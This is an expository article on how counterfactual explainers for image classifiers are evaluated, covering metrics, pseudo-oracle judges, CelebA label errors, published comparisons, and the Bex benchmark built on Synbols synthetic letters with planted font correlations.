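# Benchmarking explanation methods on synthetic data with a known generative process

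## Counterfactual explanations and the problem of judging them

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label. Engineers build one by fitting a neural network to thousands of labelled examples, and the resulting rule is encoded in a large set of numerical parameters that no person can read. Researchers in explainable AI build methods, called explainers, to explain a trained model's decisions, but they have had much less success in agreeing on how to tell a good explainer from a bad one. In the systematic review *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) found 362 publications with relevant evaluation metrics, sorted the metrics into 41 groups, and concluded that the field lacks a standard way to evaluate explanations.

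One proposed remedy is to test explainers on synthetic data in which the experimenter has set every property. *Explaining Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Velazquez, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) introduces Bex, a benchmark of this kind for image classifiers. Its images are drawn letters.

Suppose a classifier labels small black-and-white pictures "A" or "B", and it returns "A" for a slightly tilted capital A in a serif font. Why did it return that label?

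A feature attribution scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. For a picture, the scores are usually shown as a heatmap, which might mark the pixels at the foot of a letter A in red. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the picture that the classifier labels "B". In *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) point out that attributions highlight a region without indicating how the model could reach a different prediction. The red patch at the foot of the A might mean that the classifier responds to the serifs, the thickness of the stroke or the gap between the legs. If the classifier labels the same A "B" when the serifs are removed, the reader has more specific evidence of what it responds to.

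### The standard problem

Guidotti (2022), in *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, a survey, gives the usual definition. In symbols:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′, subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

Here x is the original picture, f is the classifier, and f(x) is the label it returns for x. The candidate x′ is another picture of the same format, and d is a distance function, which returns smaller numbers for more similar pictures. When there are more than two possible labels, the experimenter often chooses a target label t and requires f(x′) = t.

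Guidotti deliberately leaves "minimal" open because it has two common meanings. Sparsity means few attributes change, where an attribute is any nameable property of the input, such as the font, rotation or size of the letter. Proximity means the total change is small. A change can meet one definition but not the other. Rodríguez and colleagues give the example of a ninety-degree rotation, which changes only one attribute but makes the picture look quite unlike the original.

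Trying every x′ is hopeless, so most explainers turn the constraint into a penalty and follow gradients. The simplest of the five methods that Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Does Target Class Matter?*, re-ran on image classifiers minimises

(fₜ(x′) − pₜ)² + λ‖x′ − x‖₁

where fₜ(x′) is the probability that the classifier gives to the target label, pₜ is the probability the user wants, ‖x′ − x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute pixel changes, and λ sets how heavily those changes count.

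### Why a search over pixels finds noise

Suppose the image of the letter is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with each of the 1,024 values running from 0 for black to 1 for white. Close to a given image, the classifier's score for "B" is roughly a weighted sum of the pixels, with weight wᵢ on pixel i. If every pixel shifts by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₀₂₄|). No term cancels another, so shifts that are too small to see can together change the label.

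The distance barely reflects any of this. With ε = 0.02, the Euclidean distance between the two pictures is 0.02 × √1024 = 0.64. Removing the serifs might turn 50 pixels from black to white, which gives a distance of √50, or about 7.1. A search for the closest picture with a different label is therefore likely to end in faint speckle, which researchers call an adversarial example. The speckle meets the formal definition of a counterfactual and reveals a true fact about the classifier, but nobody can put that fact into words or act on it.

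Kareem and colleagues' measurements on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, fit this picture. The explainer with no generative model changed the images by an average Euclidean distance of 5.4, while the other four averaged between 15 and 24. They warn that staying this close to the original does not necessarily make an explanation more plausible. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the same explainer made changes about twice as large as those of three of the others, so a pixel search does not reliably find the nearest counterfactual either.

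The common way out is to stop editing pixels. A generator is a function g that turns a short list of numbers, a latent code z, into an image, and the latent space is the space of all such codes. Engineers can train a generator as half of an autoencoder, a pair of networks of which one compresses each picture into a code and the other redraws the picture from it. They can also train it against a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. Either way the explainer then works in a loop: find the code z of the original picture, add a change δ, draw x′ = g(z + δ), run the classifier on x′, and adjust δ. The explainer of Rodríguez and colleagues, DiVE, minimises a loss that for a single counterfactual amounts to

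(error of f(x′) against the desired output) + λ(‖x − x′‖₁ + γ‖δ‖₁)

The last term, weighted by γ, keeps the number of changed latent values small. If each latent value controls one nameable property, the counterfactual then changes few properties, which is the kind of sparsity people care about. The speckle mostly disappears because a generator trained on letters produces letters, and a few dozen latent values cannot set 1,024 pixels independently.

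Using a generator puts a second trained model between the classifier and the reader. If the generator has learned to draw serifs only on upright letters, an explainer that removes the serifs may also tilt the letter. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues more generally that it can be hard to tell whether a counterfactual reflects the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's biases or an accident of the optimisation. Its method drops the generator and copies pixel values from other images, guided by causal explanations of the classifier. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in DiVE, which depends on latent values that separate the properties cleanly.

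### Grading without an answer key

Judging whether an explanation is right requires knowing what the classifier's decision depended on, and anyone who knew that would not need an explainer. Suppose an explainer redraws an A in a plain font, and the classifier now labels it "B". The classifier may rely on the font, or it may rely on stroke thickness, and the generator thinned the strokes while changing the font. The image is the same in both cases. Dembinsky and colleagues make the same point about heatmaps. When a heatmap looks wrong, a human judge cannot say with confidence whether the model or the explanation is at fault, and a heatmap that looks right can come from a flawed model and an unfaithful explanation together.

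So researchers measure other things.

**Validity** is the share of counterfactuals that change the predicted label. It is easy to check, but also easy to satisfy, since adversarial speckle can change the label too. The score also depends on which target labels the experimenter requests. In Kareem and colleagues' study, the PIECE method succeeded on only 27% of attempts when they requested every possible target digit, but it reached at least one target for 79% of the images.

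**Closeness** covers proximity and sparsity. *CEL* (2026), a recent library and benchmark, measures proximity by Euclidean distance on continuous features and sparsity by the fraction of features modified. Both measures are misleading on raw pixels, as described above, because an image with added speckle counts as close to the original, and a change of font counts as an edit to dozens of separate features.

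**Plausibility** is meant to catch the speckle by measuring how closely x′ resembles real data. *CEL* fits a statistical model to the data and takes the log-likelihood of x′ under it. Other measures compare how well autoencoders trained on different classes can reconstruct x′, or average its distance to real examples of the target class. These measures should agree, but Kareem and colleagues computed the last two for 22,877 counterfactuals on MNIST and found a rank correlation of only 0.014, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.066. A deeper problem is that the most plausible "B" is a well-drawn B. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* argues that the most realistic picture of the target class need not be the most informative one for auditing a model.

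**Diversity** applies to a set of counterfactuals for the same input. Rodríguez and colleagues call a set diverse if each member changes a different set of attributes, and DiVE encourages this by penalising changes δ that point along the same line in latent space. Diversity alone is easy to achieve, since ten unrelated bits of noise are also diverse. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) compares eight algorithms on 140 datasets and reports that diversity often reduced plausibility, especially where strong relationships between variables leave little room for independent changes.

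An explainer can therefore rank high on one measure and low on another. In Guidotti's benchmark, no explainer guaranteed all the desired properties at once, and he presents the results as a showcase without claiming they are absolute truth.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compared seven automatic metrics with human ratings. In the study, 167 participants rated 85 counterfactuals for qualities such as understandability, plausibility and satisfaction, using tabular data about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Across all explanations, only the trust score, which compares how near x′ lies to real examples of its new class with how near it lies to other classes, correlated significantly with the combined rating, at 0.31. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in absolute value. Diversity (here meaning how unrelated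 the changed features within one counterfactual are to each other) correlated negatively with ratings on the mushroom data and positively on the obesity data, which makes it hard to use as a measure of quality. The study had only 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, enough to detect only large effects within each, and it used a single explainer, lay raters and no images. It can't rule out a modest link between the metrics and human judgement, but it doesn't support using one as a substitute for the other.

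### Data with a known recipe

Counterfactual explanations are hard to check against a correct answer, partly because data such as photographs come without a full list of what went into them. A generative process is the procedure that turns attribute values into data, and it is known when the experimenter wrote it or can compute with it exactly. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) includes a very simple example, a dataset called Square in which four numbers determine each image: the brightness of the square, the brightness of the background, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. Drawn letters need more attributes, and the code page of the *Bex explainability benchmark* lists font, rotation and scale among those that define its characters.

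The experimenter can use the generative process to decide which attributes matter. A causal attribute determines the true label in that process. In the running example this is the character itself, since an A is an A in any font at any angle. A correlated attribute goes with the label in the training data without determining it. If 95% of the training As have serifs and 95% of the Bs do not, font is a correlated attribute, and a classifier that used only font would still get 95% of the training pictures right. The two kinds of attribute differ in what happens to the true label when one is changed and the rest are held fixed. Changing the character changes the label, but a serif A redrawn in a plain font is still labeled "A".

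Rodríguez and colleagues had already planted a correlation of this sort in 2021, when they gave each letter of the alphabet its own set of fonts and tested whether explainers could find biases in a classifier trained on the data. Planting a correlation ensures that it exists in the data, but not that a particular classifier learned it.

Researchers disagree about whether a counterfactual should change correlated attributes. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) criticizes existing methods because they often change spurious factors, which correlate with the label but don't cause it. This criticism is fair if the user wants to know what would make the letter a B. But someone debugging the classifier wants to see those changes, because a label that flips with the font is the kind of fault they are looking for. Guidotti notes a similar split in lending,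 where a rejected applicant cannot use the advice to be younger, but an auditor may learn from it that the system is biased.

### The two complaints behind Bex

Velazquez and colleagues agree with those who see counterfactual explanations as a tool for debugging models. They describe a counterfactual explainer as a method that perturbs samples to alter the model's response "in an unexpected manner". Their first complaint is that existing metrics do not accurately reflect an explanation's value to its users.

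A trivial counterfactual changes the classifier's answer by changing the property being classified, as when an explainer turns an A into a B. Such an image is valid and plausible, and can be fairly close to the original, but it reveals no unexpected dependence. Rodríguez and colleagues, three of whom later worked on Bex, found that trivial explanations were common. For a classifier that labels faces as young or not, the share of non-trivial explanations ranged from 5% for an earlier method, Progressive Exaggeration, to 51% for the best version of their own method, DiVE. They had no known generative process for faces, so they had to use a second neural network to classify the changed faces as young or not.

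This notion of value is narrower than the one Liedeker and colleagues tested. A layperson may find a trivial counterfactual clear and satisfying, so the metrics' low correlations with lay ratings only partly support the complaint. They show that the metrics miss something users care about, but not that users care about unexpected dependences.

The second complaint is that researchers usually compare explainers on datasets such as CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the annotated attributes do not fully describe the images and some, such as "Attractive", are subjective. The comparison misses a change to the lighting on a face if no annotator recorded lighting, and a change to "Attractive" has no objectively correct value to check it against.

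## Comparing explainers on real annotated datasets

CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. Each photograph is labeled with 40 true/false attributes, including Smiling, Young, Eyeglasses and Wearing Lipstick. These attributes appeal to people who build counterfactual explainers because they name the things an explainer might change. For example, if an explainer adds lipstick to a face to make a smile classifier predict "smiling", that change corresponds to the Wearing Lipstick attribute.

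### One comparison, step by step

Rodríguez and colleagues followed the usual pattern in 2021 when they compared DiVE with two earlier explainers, xGEM and Progressive Exaggeration, on attributes such as Young.

They first trained the classifier that the explainers would explain, an ordinary neural network that takes an image of a face and returns the probability that the face is young.

Each explainer also needs its own generator. DiVE uses the decoder of an autoencoder that compresses a face into 128 numbers and is trained without attribute labels. xGEM uses an autoencoder of a different design. Progressive Exaggeration uses a generator that was trained adversarially against a second network and takes the desired change in the classifier's output as an input.

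The experimenters then ran the explainers on photographs from a held-out validation set. DiVE's search stops after at most 20 steps, by which point it has found more than 90% of its counterfactuals.

CelebA's labels don't directly show what changed in the picture, because they describe the original photographs and the counterfactual is a new image that no annotator has seen. Human labelling is expensive, so Rodríguez and colleagues used a second classifier, which they built on a face-recognition network. They counted an attribute as changed when this second classifier's predictions differed between the original and the counterfactual. They counted a counterfactual as non-trivial when the two classifiers' predictions for it differed, for instance when the first now predicted "not young" and the second still predicted "young".

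*Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) uses the same kind of judge, which it calls "the oracle", and fine-tunes it on CelebA itself. The practice continues in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), which uses an external classifier to check whether an edited face has acquired the target attribute.

### The judge is another trained network

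"Pseudo-oracle" is a better name for the second classifier, since it makes mistakes and the mistakes go into the score. Let s be the true share of non-trivial counterfactuals and e the share of images on which the pseudo-oracle is wrong about the target attribute. If it errs equally often on trivial and non-trivial counterfactuals, the experimenter will report

s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e

The first term is the share of counterfactuals that are non-trivial and recognised as such, and the second is the share that are trivial but mistaken for non-trivial. Errors pull the reported share towards 50%. With e = 10%, an explainer with a true share of 5% gets a reported share of 14%, while one with a true share of 50% stays at 50%.

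Counts of changed attributes suffer too. If the pseudo-oracle flips its answer by accident on 2% of the attributes that stayed the same, it adds almost 0.8 of an attribute to every counterfactual. In the comparison on Young, Progressive Exaggeration changed 3.74 attributes on average and the best version of DiVE changed 4.58, a difference of 0.84. (The text of the DiVE paper nonetheless credits that version of DiVE with the fewest changes.)

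The pseudo-oracle was trained on photographs, but the images it classifies come from a different generator for each explainer. It may well make more mistakes on blurry faces than on sharp ones. Its error rate would then vary by explainer, making the comparison less fair than if the rate were constant.

Rodríguez and colleagues checked their pseudo-oracle against people. They asked 20 participants whether the target attribute was present in counterfactuals made from 160 photographs. The correlation between the participants' answers and the pseudo-oracle's was statistically significant for every explainer, but it ranged only from 0.17 to 0.37. The researchers had made the test harder by deliberately including photographs on which the pseudo-oracle was unsure. Based on the participants' answers, 38.4% of the counterfactuals from xGEM+ (xGEM with DiVE's network architecture) were non-trivial,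 against 41.9% for the best version of DiVE. The pseudo-oracle's figures for the attribute Young were 18.6% and 51.1%. The two pairs are not directly comparable, because the human test covered all 40 attributes. The human test does suggest that DiVE's lead is real but much smaller than in the headline figures.

The choice of classifier used to judge the counterfactuals can also change the result. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) took 300 images from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, generated a counterfactual for each towards a similar class (a cheetah towards a leopard, for example), and tested the results on several other classifiers. ConvNeXt assigned 95% of the counterfactuals generated for it to the target class, while the other networks assigned between 28% and 54% of the same images to that class. The highest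 of these figures came from Swin-L, whose accuracy is almost identical to ConvNeXt's. Likewise, of the other networks, ConvNeXt assigned the most of Swin-L's counterfactuals to the target class. Perhaps networks of similar quality learn similar patterns. If so, the most accurate judge available is also the most likely to share the faults that the explainer is supposed to expose.

There is also no agreement on how to interpret different predictions from the two networks. Suppose the classifier under explanation now predicts "leopard" and the second network still predicts "cheetah". Väth and colleagues treat this as a sign of an adversarial example, so it lowers the validity score, although they add that the fault may lie with the classifier. The DiVE rule counts the same pair of predictions as a success. The difference could come from the classifier's real dependence on something irrelevant,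 from speckle, or from a mistake by the second network, and the two predictions alone aren't enough to determine which.

### What the 40 labels leave out and get wrong

The pseudo-oracle can only detect changes in annotated attributes. CelebA has four labels for hair colour, two for straight and wavy hair, and others for bangs, baldness and a receding hairline, but none for hair length. If an explainer changes a classifier's prediction to "female" by lengthening the hair, it has found something a developer would want to know, but the count of changed attributes does not include it. Rodríguez and colleagues give skin colour as an example of a change that would reveal a bias in a smile classifier, but CelebA's only label for skin colour is Pale Skin.

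Some of CelebA's labels are subjective. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently annotate 1,000 CelebA faces with all 40 attributes. The annotators disagreed about Attractive on 377 faces, and about High Cheekbones, Pointy Nose and Oval Face on 512, 490 and 466, close to the 500 expected from coin tosses. Only 12 attributes reached 95% agreement. Smiling and Young, the two attributes that researchers most often use explainers on, did not, with disagreements on 141 and 169 faces. So when a score depends on whether a counterfactual still looks young, it depends on a label that two careful people would disagree about for roughly one unedited face in six.

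The labels that CelebA ships with have a further problem, which is plain error. Its creators state that a professional labelling company assigned the values and do not explain how. Wu and colleagues audited the 12 attributes on which their own annotators had agreed best, examining at least 500 images for each value of each attribute and settling disagreements by discussion. These are some of the error rates they found:

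| Attribute | Wrong among "true" labels | Wrong among "false" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Male | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Mouth Slightly Open | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| No Beard | 1.2% | 39.2% |
| Bald | 43.4% | 0.4% |
| Goatee | 57.4% | 1.0% |

Some of the highest error rates are for rare values. Few celebrities are bald, so an error rate of 43% among "bald" labels affects few images. But Mouth Slightly Open is true for about half the faces, and its error rates imply that roughly one label in nine is wrong. The paper's abstract swaps the two rates for this attribute, but the table and the later discussion are consistent.

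One weakness of the audit is that the auditors looked at cropped faces, while the company may have looked at whole photographs, which would explain many of the "errors" for necklaces and neckties. But other checks also found errors in CelebA's labels. *MAAD-Face* (2020) had people verify the annotations and put their overall correctness at 85%, with two attributes below 70%. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) found inconsistent labels even for hats and eyeglasses. Wu and colleagues also identified 5,068 pairs of images that show the same face twice, where any difference in the labels must come from a mistake or from image editing. The labels for Attractive differed in 482 pairs and those for Smiling in 196.

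Wrong labels affect a comparison of explainers twice, because both the classifier being explained and a pseudo-oracle fine-tuned on CelebA learned from them. If both networks learned to classify slightly parted lips as closed, they will make the same mistake on such a face, and comparing their outputs will not reveal it.

### What the DiVE experiments measured

DiVE scored best on most of the measures in the 2021 paper, but much of its lead came from the generator. Rodríguez and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images as encoded by a neural network, with lower scores being better. For counterfactuals on Smiling, DiVE scored 29.4, Progressive Exaggeration 35.8 and xGEM 106.3. Giving xGEM the same network architecture as DiVE improved its score to 66.9. Training DiVE's autoencoder to match pixels instead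 of another network's features worsened DiVE's score to 55.9. Neither change affects how the explainer searches, and each moved the score by much more than the 6.4 points between DiVE and Progressive Exaggeration.

The share of non-trivial explanations shows the same thing. On Young, xGEM+ reached 18.6% and plain DiVE 43.5%. When xGEM+ used DiVE's type of autoencoder, which separates the factors of variation better, its share rose to 34.6%. The generator therefore accounted for about two thirds of the gap, which someone who read only the comparison between the original methods would have attributed to the search.

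Another experiment came closer to having a correct answer, because the experimenters planted the fault themselves. They trained one smile classifier on a selection of CelebA in which the men smile and the women do not, and a second one on data without this bias. An explainer that works should change a person's gender often when it explains the biased classifier and seldom when it explains the other. When the target was "smiling", the share of counterfactuals with a changed gender was as follows:

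| | Progressive Exaggeration | xGEM+ | DiVE | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased classifier | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Unbiased classifier | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

All three explainers distinguished the two classifiers but fell far short of the reference value for the biased one. It isn't clear that they should have reached it. Rodríguez and colleagues derived the reference value from the difference between the classifier's accuracy on men and on women, to estimate how much of the planted bias it had learned. That is a reasonable measure of bias, but it isn't a share of counterfactuals. A classifier can rely heavily on gender and still respond to a change in the mouth alone, in which case an explainer that edits only the mouth has made no error.

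For their experiment with letters and planted fonts, they used a program called Synbols to draw 100,000 black-and-white images of 48 Latin characters in more than a thousand fonts. They trained the autoencoder on 32 of the characters. For the other 16, they sorted the fonts into 16 groups by appearance and gave each character its own group. The explainers then had to change the classifier's answer without changing the character. The methods ranked in the same order as on CelebA: the versions of DiVE that avoid the most influential latent directions did best and xGEM+ did worst. This held even though the autoencoder had never seen the 16 characters.

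These letters have no missing attributes or labelling errors because the drawing program recorded the character and font of each original image. But the autoencoder generated the counterfactuals, which had no such record, so the experiment still needed a trained network to evaluate them.

### Five explainers, two datasets

A study can avoid attribute labels by explaining a classifier of digits or objects and scoring only what a computer can measure directly. Kareem and colleagues did this on a large scale, re-running five explainers on six network architectures for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. Alibi-CF edits pixels directly. Min-Edit, C-Min-Edit and PIECE search the latent space of a generator, and alibi-Proto-CF combines an autoencoder with a prototype for each class. Each explainer had to turn each of 100 images per network into every other class, whereas earlier comparisons had usually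 used a single target class.

The percentages below give the share of all image-target combinations that succeeded, and the share of images for which at least one target did.

| Explainer | MNIST, all targets | MNIST, at least one | CIFAR-10, all targets | CIFAR-10, at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 68.7 | 98.8 | 99.3 | 100 |
| alibi-Proto-CF | 67.2 | 100 | 65.8 | 100 |
| Min-Edit | 61.7 | 97.6 | 98.5 | 100 |
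| alibi-CF | 60.6 | 76.6 | 91.7 | 100 |
| PIECE | 27.2 | 78.8 | 75.5 | 99.0 |

When every target counts, C-Min-Edit leads on both datasets, while alibi-Proto-CF is second on MNIST and last on CIFAR-10. When one target per image is enough, alibi-Proto-CF is first on MNIST, and the explainers score almost the same on CIFAR-10. Results also vary between pairs of digits. PIECE turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%, so testing only easy pairs would overstate an explainer's success rate.

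Kareem and colleagues consider their results fairly stable because the best explainer on each metric is mostly the same for both datasets. This holds for success and some of the plausibility measures, but not for size, where alibi-CF lost its lead to PIECE on CIFAR-10. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* compares four newer explainers, and the best one on its measure of resistance to adversarial changes also depends on the dataset. ACE was best on CelebA's smile attribute, while the paper's own method was best on the other five datasets.

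The plausibility measures can contradict each other about a single explainer. Alibi-Proto-CF gave the most plausible images on both datasets according to the measure that compares autoencoders for the original and target classes. Kareem and colleagues added Moran's index, which is near 1 when neighbouring pixels have similar values, near 0 for random noise and −1 for a perfect checkerboard. Alibi-Proto-CF scored worst on this index, averaging 0.50 on each dataset, while the other explainers averaged about 0.7 on MNIST and above 0.8 on CIFAR-10. In one of their examples, it turned a 7 into a "3" by leaving a checkerboard pattern in the corner. Moran's index seems to be right here, but it would also give a high score to any smooth image, whether or not it looked like a digit.

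The explainers also used different neural-network libraries. The two alibi explainers run in Keras and the other three in PyTorch, so Kareem and colleagues had to train the network twice for most architectures. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network was 62.1% accurate in Keras and 57.8% in PyTorch, while ResNet8 was 72.0% accurate in Keras and 77.2% in PyTorch. The explainers were therefore not explaining the same classifier, and a difference between an alibi method and PIECE may be partly due to a difference between the two networks.

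For one MNIST architecture, Kareem and colleagues avoided the second training run by converting the stored weights from one library's format to the other's. The converted network was the only one on which alibi-CF failed on almost every attempt. If its success rate there was close to zero, it must have averaged about 73% over the other five networks, which is higher than C-Min-Edit's average over all six. The conversion therefore puts the ranking in doubt, although these averages don't show whether alibi-CF would have come first without that network, since the other explainers' figures would also change. Kareem and colleagues attribute other failures to time limits, to settings that restrict the search too much, and to bugs in the original code.

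### Would a common protocol be enough?

Many of these problems look like the result of careless experimental practice, and the natural response is to standardise. *CEL* is the most thorough recent attempt. It covers 14 explainers and 18 datasets, most of them tables of real records on subjects such as income, credit and the strength of concrete. All 14 explainers were written or rewritten to share one interface. They get the same training and test splits, preprocessing, trained models and limits on which features they may change, and each metric has a single definition. This protocol should make accidents like the one with the converted network much rarer. It also means that if one explainer makes smaller changes than another, the difference can't come from a different classifier.

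Tabular data also doesn't require a pseudo-oracle. Each column is a named attribute with an exact value, so anyone can count the changed attributes by comparing two rows. CelebA images don't allow this comparison, so a common protocol for images would still need a way to identify the attributes of a generated face.

Even so, *CEL* finds no overall winner. CADEX made the smallest changes and DiCE changed the fewest features. PPCEF and CCHVAE almost always reached the desired prediction and stayed close to the distribution of the data. Average running time ranged from 11.7 seconds for CCHVAE to 474 seconds for CEGP. *CEL* concludes that users should choose a method according to their application, which is sensible advice if they know which property the application needs.

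A standardised metric can still favour some methods over others. *CEL* scores plausibility using a normalising flow, a type of neural network. PPCEF uses one to generate its counterfactuals, so it optimises something close to what the metric measures. Two of the people who built *CEL* also developed PPCEF. PPCEF's high plausibility score may be deserved, but scoring plausibility with a different type of model would be a more independent test.

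No protocol of this kind can show which explanation is correct. Suppose a model rejects a loan application mainly because of the applicant's postcode. One explainer reports that a slightly higher income would have changed the decision, and another reports that a different postcode would have. Both counterfactuals get the loan approved, change one feature, and describe plausible people. *CEL* would rank higher whichever is closer to the original application or more typical of the data. Neither criterion measures which explainer found the main reason, and running the comparison on 18 datasets with identical splits makes the ranking more reproducible but not more correct.

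Kareem and colleagues fault Bex for relying on one synthetic dataset, but they also mention synthetic data as a possible way around what they call the main obstacle to measuring whether a counterfactual reflects the model. That obstacle is the lack of a ground truth. Synthetic data helps only if the score uses what the experimenter knows. *CEL* includes artificial datasets, among them Moons, in which the points of each class form a half-circle. The experimenter knows exactly how those points were generated, but *CEL* scores counterfactuals on Moons with the same metrics it applies to credit records.

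## The synthetic image generator and the classifier to be explained

Velazquez and colleagues based the Bex score on the list of attribute values behind each image, which the experimenter knows. The values come from Synbols, the program Rodríguez and colleagues had used to draw their letters with planted fonts. *Towards Robustness in Computer-based Image Understanding* (Velázquez Dorta, 2023), the doctoral thesis of the benchmark's first author, describes how the images and labels were made.

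### From attribute values to a drawn letter

In *Synbols*, Lacoste, Rodríguez and colleagues (2020) wanted images small enough for quick experiments but with more varied content than handwritten digits. Synbols samples a character, font, language, position, scale and rotation, and whether the symbol is bold or italic, then draws the symbol with a vector-graphics library. It saves the image with these attribute values and a mask of the symbol's pixels. Most of their experiments used 32 by 32 pixel images, although characters stay readable at 8 by 8.

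The fonts come from Google's public repository, which has more than a thousand. Some are nearly identical, and a correlation planted in one of two identical-looking fonts would be impossible to see. Lacoste and colleagues therefore trained a network to tell the fonts apart and used its misclassifications to filter out near-duplicates.

Each attribute has a default distribution, which the user can replace with a line of code. Horizontal and vertical position vary uniformly between −1 and 1 by default, and widening the range to between −2 and 2 pushes some symbols partly off the picture. Changing attributes one at a time keeps them independent, so a serif font is as likely on an A as on a B. Synbols also lets the user define several attributes jointly, which Lacoste and colleagues intended for studying causal structure among them. To plant a correlation, the user chooses a joint distribution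 in which some fonts are more likely on some characters.

### The seven attributes of a Bex image

Bex uses a reduced, black-and-white version of Synbols, without textures, distracting symbols, or bold or italic type. Velázquez Dorta lists seven attributes that define every image.

| Attribute | Values | Relation to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Character | 48 | Determines it |
| Font | 48 | 6 or 10 fonts correlated with it, the others independent |
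| Background colour | 2 | None |
| Horizontal position | Continuous | None |
| Vertical position | Continuous | None |
| Rotation | Continuous | None |
| Scale | Continuous | None |

The three discrete attributes give 48 × 48 × 2 = 4,608 combinations, not counting changes in a letter's position, rotation or size. The thesis chapter on Bex gives neither the ranges of the four continuous attributes nor the number of images, both of which affect how hard the characters are to recognise. In the Synbols experiments, a 12-layer residual network (a common type of image classifier) classified the 48 characters with 95.4% accuracy using a dataset of 100,000 images and 98.9% using a million. Its accuracy fell to 82.4% on letters at rotations missing from its training data.

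### What "fully described" means

Velazquez and colleagues say that the annotated attributes fully describe their images. Velázquez Dorta reports that the team trained a neural network, the generator g, on Synbols images to produce an image x from a list of attribute values z. The team then used g, rather than Synbols itself, to generate the benchmark's datasets.

The generator is deterministic, so x = g(z) with no random term. The same seven values always produce an identical image, so unrecorded attributes explain none of the variation between images. In CelebA, by contrast, photographs with the same 40 labels can still differ greatly.

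Full description in this sense leaves three gaps. One is that an attribute can combine several visible properties. If a font has serifs and thin strokes, Bex records a switch to it only as a change of font, so it can't distinguish a classifier that responds to the serifs from one that responds to the strokes. It can only establish that the answer depended on something that comes with the font. Bex therefore can't resolve the ambiguity between font and stroke thickness that made the redrawn A in the earlier example hard to interpret.

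The picture also doesn't always determine the values used to generate it. With enough rotation, an "n" and a "u" can produce the same pixels. Velázquez Dorta calls the generator non-reversible for this reason. The same ambiguity affects the reference classifier, which needs to know the character.

The last gap is that the recorded values don't describe every image the generator can draw. Fonts and characters are separate items in a list, but the generator can move smoothly from one to the next, and partway between two letters it draws a blend. The images in the dataset all use listed values, but an explainer can produce images in between. Velázquez Dorta shows counterfactuals in which two letters have merged or a consonant has gained an accent mark. The code z for such an image is known exactly, but no character in the alphabet matches what a person sees. He also acknowledges that the generator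 can have implicit biases, without specifying them.

A trained network that imitates the exact drawing program replaces it because many explainers follow gradients, so they need to calculate how each pixel would respond to a slight change in an attribute. They can do this with the network because it is differentiable.

*Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) avoids using a learned generator. Its experiments use an extension of 3D Shapes, a synthetic dataset of 480,000 images, in which the experimenters designed an artificial causal structure for the factors. To find out what the classifier would have predicted had one factor been different, they looked up the image with that factor changed. The images are exact, and no second network can introduce errors. Orientation takes 15 values, and the other factors have 32,000 combinations, which is manageable. The same approach would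 be awkward for Bex. Allowing just 15 values for each of the four continuous attributes would require 4,608 × 15⁴, or about 233 million, images, and a look-up table still wouldn't supply gradients.

### The label and the planted fonts

The classifier in Bex doesn't tell A from B. The 48 characters are numbered, and the true label is the remainder when the character's number is divided by two:

y = character mod 2

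If "a", "b" and "c" were numbered 1, 2 and 3, "a" and "c" would have label 1 and "b" would have label 0. Each label covers 24 characters. Character is the only causal attribute.

Under this rule, the characters with odd numbers presumably have no shape in common, so a classifier can't learn one visual cue for each label and has to recognise the characters more or less one by one. Some of the differences are small, because the 48 characters include accented letters and adding or removing an accent can change the label. A font that appears mainly with one label is a much simpler cue.

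According to Velázquez Dorta, an attribute can be correlated with the label because the label influences it, as when dogs tend to wear collars, or because something else influences both. In Bex, the font is correlated with the label. The other five attributes (background colour, the two positions, rotation and scale) are independent of it.

The four settings combine 6 or 10 correlated fonts with a level of 0.5 or 0.95. Fonts are values of a single attribute. With the setting at 6, six of the 48 fonts are correlated with the label and the other 42 are independent of it. The thesis refers in one place to the "number of spuriously correlated attributes", but Bex has only six attributes besides the character, so ten of them can't be correlated.

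Velázquez Dorta points out that having more correlated fonts also makes an explainer more likely to succeed by hitting one by accident. He expected a higher level to help explainers that follow gradients, because the classifier would respond more sharply to the fonts.

### How much the font gives away

Unlike the 95% in the earlier serif example, the level in Bex can hardly be the share of images in which the font matches the label. If it were, the font and label would be uncorrelated at a level of 0.5. At 0.10, which the experiments also include, the font would mismatch the label in 90% of images and so would still predict it well.

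Velázquez Dorta writes of "50% and 95% correlation" and gives no formula. The most natural reading is that a share c of the images get a font tied to their own label, and the rest get a font chosen without regard to the label. A predictor that uses only the font is then right on the first share and right half the time on the rest:

accuracy = c + (1 − c)/2 = (1 + c)/2

The result is the same if the level is instead an ordinary correlation coefficient between the label and the best guess from the font, as long as the two labels are equally common and the errors are symmetrical.

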